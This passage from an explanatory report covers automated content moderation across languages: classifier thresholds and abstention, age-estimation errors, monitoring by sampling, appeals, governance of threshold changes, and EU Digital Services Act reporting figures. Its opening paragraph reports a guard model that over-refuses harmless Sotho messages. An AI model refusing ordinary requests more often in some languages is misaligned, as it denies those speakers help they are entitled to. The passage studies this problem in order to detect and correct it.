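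A chatbot can refuse more often in one language than in another because of the guard model around it. Faisal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B often rated harmless sentences as more toxic in Sotho than in English. If a company put a model with that fault in front of a chatbot and blocked every message the model couldn't classify confidently, Sotho speakers would get refusals that English speakers don't. To detect this, the company needs to test the system with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds or shoot a portrait, written by native speakers of each language. Tests that use only harmful requests would miss the problem, because a chatbot that refuses everything scores well on them.

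Age checks apply the same default to people instead of messages. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether users were under 18 and apply its settings for minors when their age was unclear. The company began rolling the system out widely in January 2026. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its system restricts 95% of the minors and 10% of the adults. It then restricts 95,000 minors and 90,000 adults, so almost half of the restricted users are adults. Restricting these adults is still easier to defend than removing posts at a similar error rate. They keep most of the service and can correct the mistake at once, while a minor the system misses might be asking about self-harm.

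Correcting a mistaken age decision also carries risks. In 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Selfie checks can also be less accurate for some groups. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from faces, and error rates were almost always higher for women than for men. The operator should therefore count how many adults in each group it restricts, how many try to correct the error, and how many succeed.

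### When temporary caution is defensible

Lower thresholds need an end date set when they start, perhaps a week out, and should be renewed only if new measurements support it. Without an end date, an emergency setting can outlast the surge that justified it, because the people who would benefit from removing it are mostly users whose posts are no longer visible. The operator should also record which posts it removed only because of the temporary rule, so it can recheck and restore them once the rule ends, without waiting for each author to appeal.

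Human review matters most where the classifier's decision would otherwise be final. If reviewers can't check every post in the widened range, they can at least decide the appeals, since a classifier that rechecks its own decision will usually repeat it. No strike should count until a person has confirmed the violation. For disturbing but possibly lawful images, a warning screen protects viewers and leaves the post available, so the operator should try that before removing the post.

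Authors need to know that an automated system acted, that a temporary rule was in force, and how to reach a person. Telling them takes little effort and leads to appeals, which they would not know to make if the demotion were secret. The operator can use those appeals to see where the rule is failing.

The operator can use sampling to decide whether to keep the looser rule. BSR recommended that Meta have a team or procedure to measure both wrongful removals and missed violations during a crisis. In the worked example, the operator could have native speakers label 400 of the 20,320 posts that only the looser rule blocks, all on the same day. They would find about 49 violations, or 12%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 16%. With the same losses as before, blocking these posts does less harm than allowing them only if at least 29% are violations. One day's sample would therefore be enough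 to justify ending the looser rule or sending these posts to reviewers.

The operator has to draw that sample separately for each language and dialect the rule covers, because a surge in one may justify a threshold that only does harm in another. A decision to allow everything in a language without a classifier needs the same end date, along with a sample of the posts that stay up.

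## Monitoring and reporting results by language

Thresholds that passed every test before launch can stop working when the model, the policy or the way people write changes. To find out whether a group's abstention policy still works, the operator has to keep labelling that group's posts, including ones that no reviewer would otherwise see.

### Sampling the posts nobody reviews

Reviewers' decisions are the cheapest source of labels, but they cover mainly posts that the classifier was unsure about, so they don't show how often it errs on the posts it decides on its own. If a new insult spreads and the classifier confidently scores posts containing it at 0.05, the system allows them all and the review queue looks normal.

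The operator needs a random sample of automatically decided posts from each group, perhaps every month. Native speakers should label the posts without seeing the classifier's verdict. The operator also has to keep blocked posts long enough to sample them.

Suppose selective error in one language was 5% at launch, and the operator wants to notice if it rises to 8%. In 400 decided posts, the operator should expect 20 errors at the old rate and 32 at the new one. The actual count will vary by chance at either rate, so the alarm threshold has to be somewhere between 20 and 32.

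| Decided posts labelled | Errors that set off the alarm | Chance of an alarm if error is still 5% | Chance of an alarm if error is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 28% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 54% |
| 400 | 28 | 5% | 79% |
| 650 | 47 | 1% | 78% |

The operator would usually miss the change with 100 posts but would catch it about four times in five with 400. At $0.30 per label, as in the earlier budget, labelling 400 posts costs $120 per language. But an operator that monitors 20 languages this way should expect about one false alarm a month. Labelling 650 posts per language reduces that to about two a year. If the 5% is an estimate from an earlier sample, a similarly reliable comparison needs about 830 posts in each sample.

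This test mostly detects false positives, because violations are rare. Suppose the classifier decides 100,000 posts a month, and 1,000 of them are violations. It misses 300 of those and wrongly blocks 4,700 acceptable posts, which gives a selective error of 5%. If the misses double, selective error rises only to 5.3%, even though recall (the share of violations that the classifier catches) falls from 70% to 40%.

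Recall therefore needs its own estimate. Wei (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, finds that recall can be estimated efficiently with stratified sampling, such as sampling high- and low-scoring posts at different rates. Suppose 240 of the 300 missed violations are among the 9,600 highest-scoring allowed posts, and the other 60 among the remaining 85,000. Labelling 800 of the high-scoring posts and 1,200 of the rest gives as precise an estimate as labelling about 4,000 allowed posts at random. Even then, the estimate could easily be off by half, so the operator may have to pool several months of data before judging the number of missed violations in a small language.

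### Why appeals are a weak signal

Operators receive appeals without any extra data collection, and many appeals succeed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These rates show that platforms make many moderation mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate the total, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected.

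Suppose a platform wrongly removes 500 posts in one language and 1,000 in another. If users appeal 20% of these removals in the first language and 4% in the second, and every appeal succeeds, the platform reverses 100 removals in the first and 40 in the second. Judged by reversals alone, the second language appears to have fewer than half as many wrongful removals as the first, although it has twice as many.

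Real differences in appeal rates can be even larger. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study, compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok received about 48 complaints for every 1,000 moderation actions it took on its own initiative, while Pinterest received about two. The comparison is rough because complaints can also concern other decisions. According to the study, few complaints could mean that moderation is accurate, or that users don't know about a restriction or find the complaint process unclear.

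The share of successful appeals is also hard to interpret. LinkedIn reversed, at least in part, 69% of the decisions users complained about, and X reversed 6%. X's figure is low largely because three-quarters of its complaints never reached a decision. A language could have a low reversal rate for the same reason, or because the people deciding its appeals don't understand the dialect.

Missed harm rarely leads to an appeal, because the target of an abusive post has to see it, report it, and then complain when the platform leaves it up. Reporting can also be difficult. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used misleading designs that made it hard to report illegal content.

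Appeals are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If complaints about one phrase suddenly rise in one language, the operator can label a sample of posts containing that phrase. It shouldn't change a threshold based on the complaints alone.

### When to recalibrate

The monthly sample is too slow for changes that the operator makes or can foresee. The table lists the changes that should prompt new thresholds, or at least an immediate check of the old ones.

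| Trigger | How the operator notices | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the classifier, its prompt or the language identifier | It plans the release | Rescore the calibration set and recompute every group's thresholds before release |
| Policy change | It plans the change | Relabel the calibration posts that the new rule affects |
| Crisis | News, or a surge in reports | Label a fresh sample in each affected language within a day or two |
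| Shift in the mix of dialects | Labellers record the dialect of each sampled post | Compute error by dialect |
| Alarm from the monthly sample | Too many errors | Check the labels, then look for the cause |

A change in the mix of dialects can raise a group's error even if the classifier works as before. Suppose selective error is 4% in Egyptian Arabic and 9% in Moroccan Arabic, and the operator treats all Arabic as one group. If 20% of the decided posts are Moroccan and the rest are Egyptian, the group's error is 5%. If the platform becomes popular in Morocco and the Moroccan share rises to 80%, the group's error rises to 8%. The operator could set separate thresholds for Moroccan Arabic if it can identify the dialect reliably enough.

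The abstention rate gives a quicker warning because it needs no labels. If the rate for Swahili jumps from 20% to 30% in a week, the operator should take the next sample early. A steady rate is weak reassurance because confident errors don't affect it. Automatic monitoring also missed most small shifts in experiments by Priye and colleagues.

### Who may change a threshold

A team with a long review queue benefits from a narrower abstention band, while a team responsible for harmful content benefits from blocking more, so neither should be able to change a group's thresholds alone. Someone who knows the language's error data should propose each change, and someone responsible for moderation quality across all languages should approve it after asking a native speaker to look at examples. In an emergency, a duty manager could act alone, but the change should expire after, say, 72 hours unless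 a second person approves it.

The system should refuse any change that lacks a complete record. This invented record follows an alarm in Moroccan Arabic:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Block above 0.96 instead of 0.93 |
| Evidence | After a new model version, 33 errors in 400 decided posts, 27 of them wrongful removals |
| Expected effect | Of 10,000 posts decided each week, about 900 go to review instead, including 400 acceptable ones; selective error falls from 8.3% to about 4.7% |
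| Review capacity | Moroccan reviewers can check 1,000 more posts a week |
| Proposed and approved by | Arabic data lead; head of moderation quality |
| Next check | New sample of 400 decided posts in two weeks |
| If the change fails | Return to the previous model version |

The expected effect is the most important entry, because the operator can compare it with the next sample. An auditor can also use the record to work out which rule applied to a post on a given day. Without such records, outsiders have to rely on leaks, as they did to learn the percentages in Meta's threshold cuts of October 2023.

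### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish some of these measurements. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations for providers of intermediary services*, requires a report at least once a year. For automated moderation, the report must include its purposes, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

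Very large platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states. Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, also requires them to report the moderator counts by language described earlier and the moderators' qualifications and language skills.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the templates that services have had to use since July 2025. Services must report each moderation system's accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content".

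An item in several languages counts under the language of the part that breaks the rules. A German video that breaks them only in its English subtitles counts as English. If both parts break them equally, the video counts under both languages. An image without offending text or speech counts under no language. Moderators count for a language if they have at least level B2 in it, the fourth of six levels on the European scale.

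The wording on recall is puzzling, because nobody can learn from removed content alone how much a system missed. Wei notes that the Act doesn't specify how platforms should report recall, and sees a need for legal clarification. A platform could compare its removals with all violations in a random sample of posts, or only with violations it already knows about, which would give a much higher figure.

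### The first reports in the common format

Platforms published the first reports based on these templates in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the overall figures and checked whether each platform had broken them down by language.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
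| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

The EU has 24 official languages, so only Facebook and Instagram met the requirement in full. LinkedIn's entry is uncertain, because Trujillo and colleagues also describe its figures as a breakdown by country. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, since a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

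Even the overall figures are hard to interpret and to compare between platforms. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed nearly half of the violations, which is possible when violations are rare.

Some of the figures also indicate what kind of sample the platform used. Suppose TikTok's sample contained 1,000 violations. The system would have caught 938 of them at the reported recall, and wrongly removed about 23 acceptable items at the reported precision. If the sample contained nothing else, the system would have been right on 91.7% of items. The reported accuracy is 91.8%, so if all three figures describe one sample, it included hardly any acceptable items that the system left alone, and it can't have been a random sample of ordinary posts. By the same arithmetic, YouTube's figures fit a sample in which about 1% of items were violations. The gap in recall between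 the two platforms may therefore reflect different methods more than different systems.

Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same sample. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89.6%, but it reported 84%. The figures might be averages over several systems. Snap replaced its original report with a second version on 1 April 2026, according to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), so anyone citing the numbers should say which version they used.

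The reports also conflict with the EU's public database, to which platforms must submit an explanation of each restriction. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented the shared categories as a way to find such mismatches. Trujillo and colleagues found large mismatches in the number of restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative under their own rules, excluding ads. YouTube reported 30 million, but the database contained 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, but the database contained 150,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as not automated, even though it had acted almost instantly.

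Some mistakes were simpler. TikTok used country codes for seven languages in its file on moderators, and YouTube gave ranges where the template required single values. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. These checks would catch wrong codes and missing languages, but not a recall figure from an unrepresentative sample.

According to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, Meta reported accuracy for all 24 languages but listed moderators for only 23, with one for Maltese and two for Latvian. A platform with so few moderators for a language would struggle to label 400 posts a month on top of normal review work. Readers therefore need to know how many posts each language's accuracy figure is based on and who labelled them.

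### What the duty leaves out

The reporting duty covers only official EU languages, so a platform doesn't have to publish accuracy figures for Arabic, Turkish or Ukrainian, although millions of people in the EU speak them. The reporting templates have no rows for dialects either, so poor results in Bavarian would barely change the German figure. Platforms are asked to report how accuracy varies between demographic categories only "where possible".

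They also have no field for abstention. X's *DSA Transparency Report* states that items flagged by X's models go to human reviewers or, in some cases, straight to automatic action, depending on the model's past accuracy. The required accuracy figures don't show how often each happens in French or Polish. Two languages could have the same precision and recall while the classifier abstains on 5% of posts in one and 40% in the other, and people in the second might wait days for a decision.

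The templates don't break down appeals by language, and the accuracy measures leave out posts that a system demotes instead of removing. Platforms must describe how they govern moderation and what safeguards they apply, but a general description is enough, so they don't have to publish a log of threshold changes.

Platforms can fill these gaps without new rules. The templates include a column for contextual information, where a platform could add each language's abstention rate, the typical wait for review and the number of labelled posts behind the accuracy figures. It could publish the same numbers for Arabic and other unofficial languages in a separate table.
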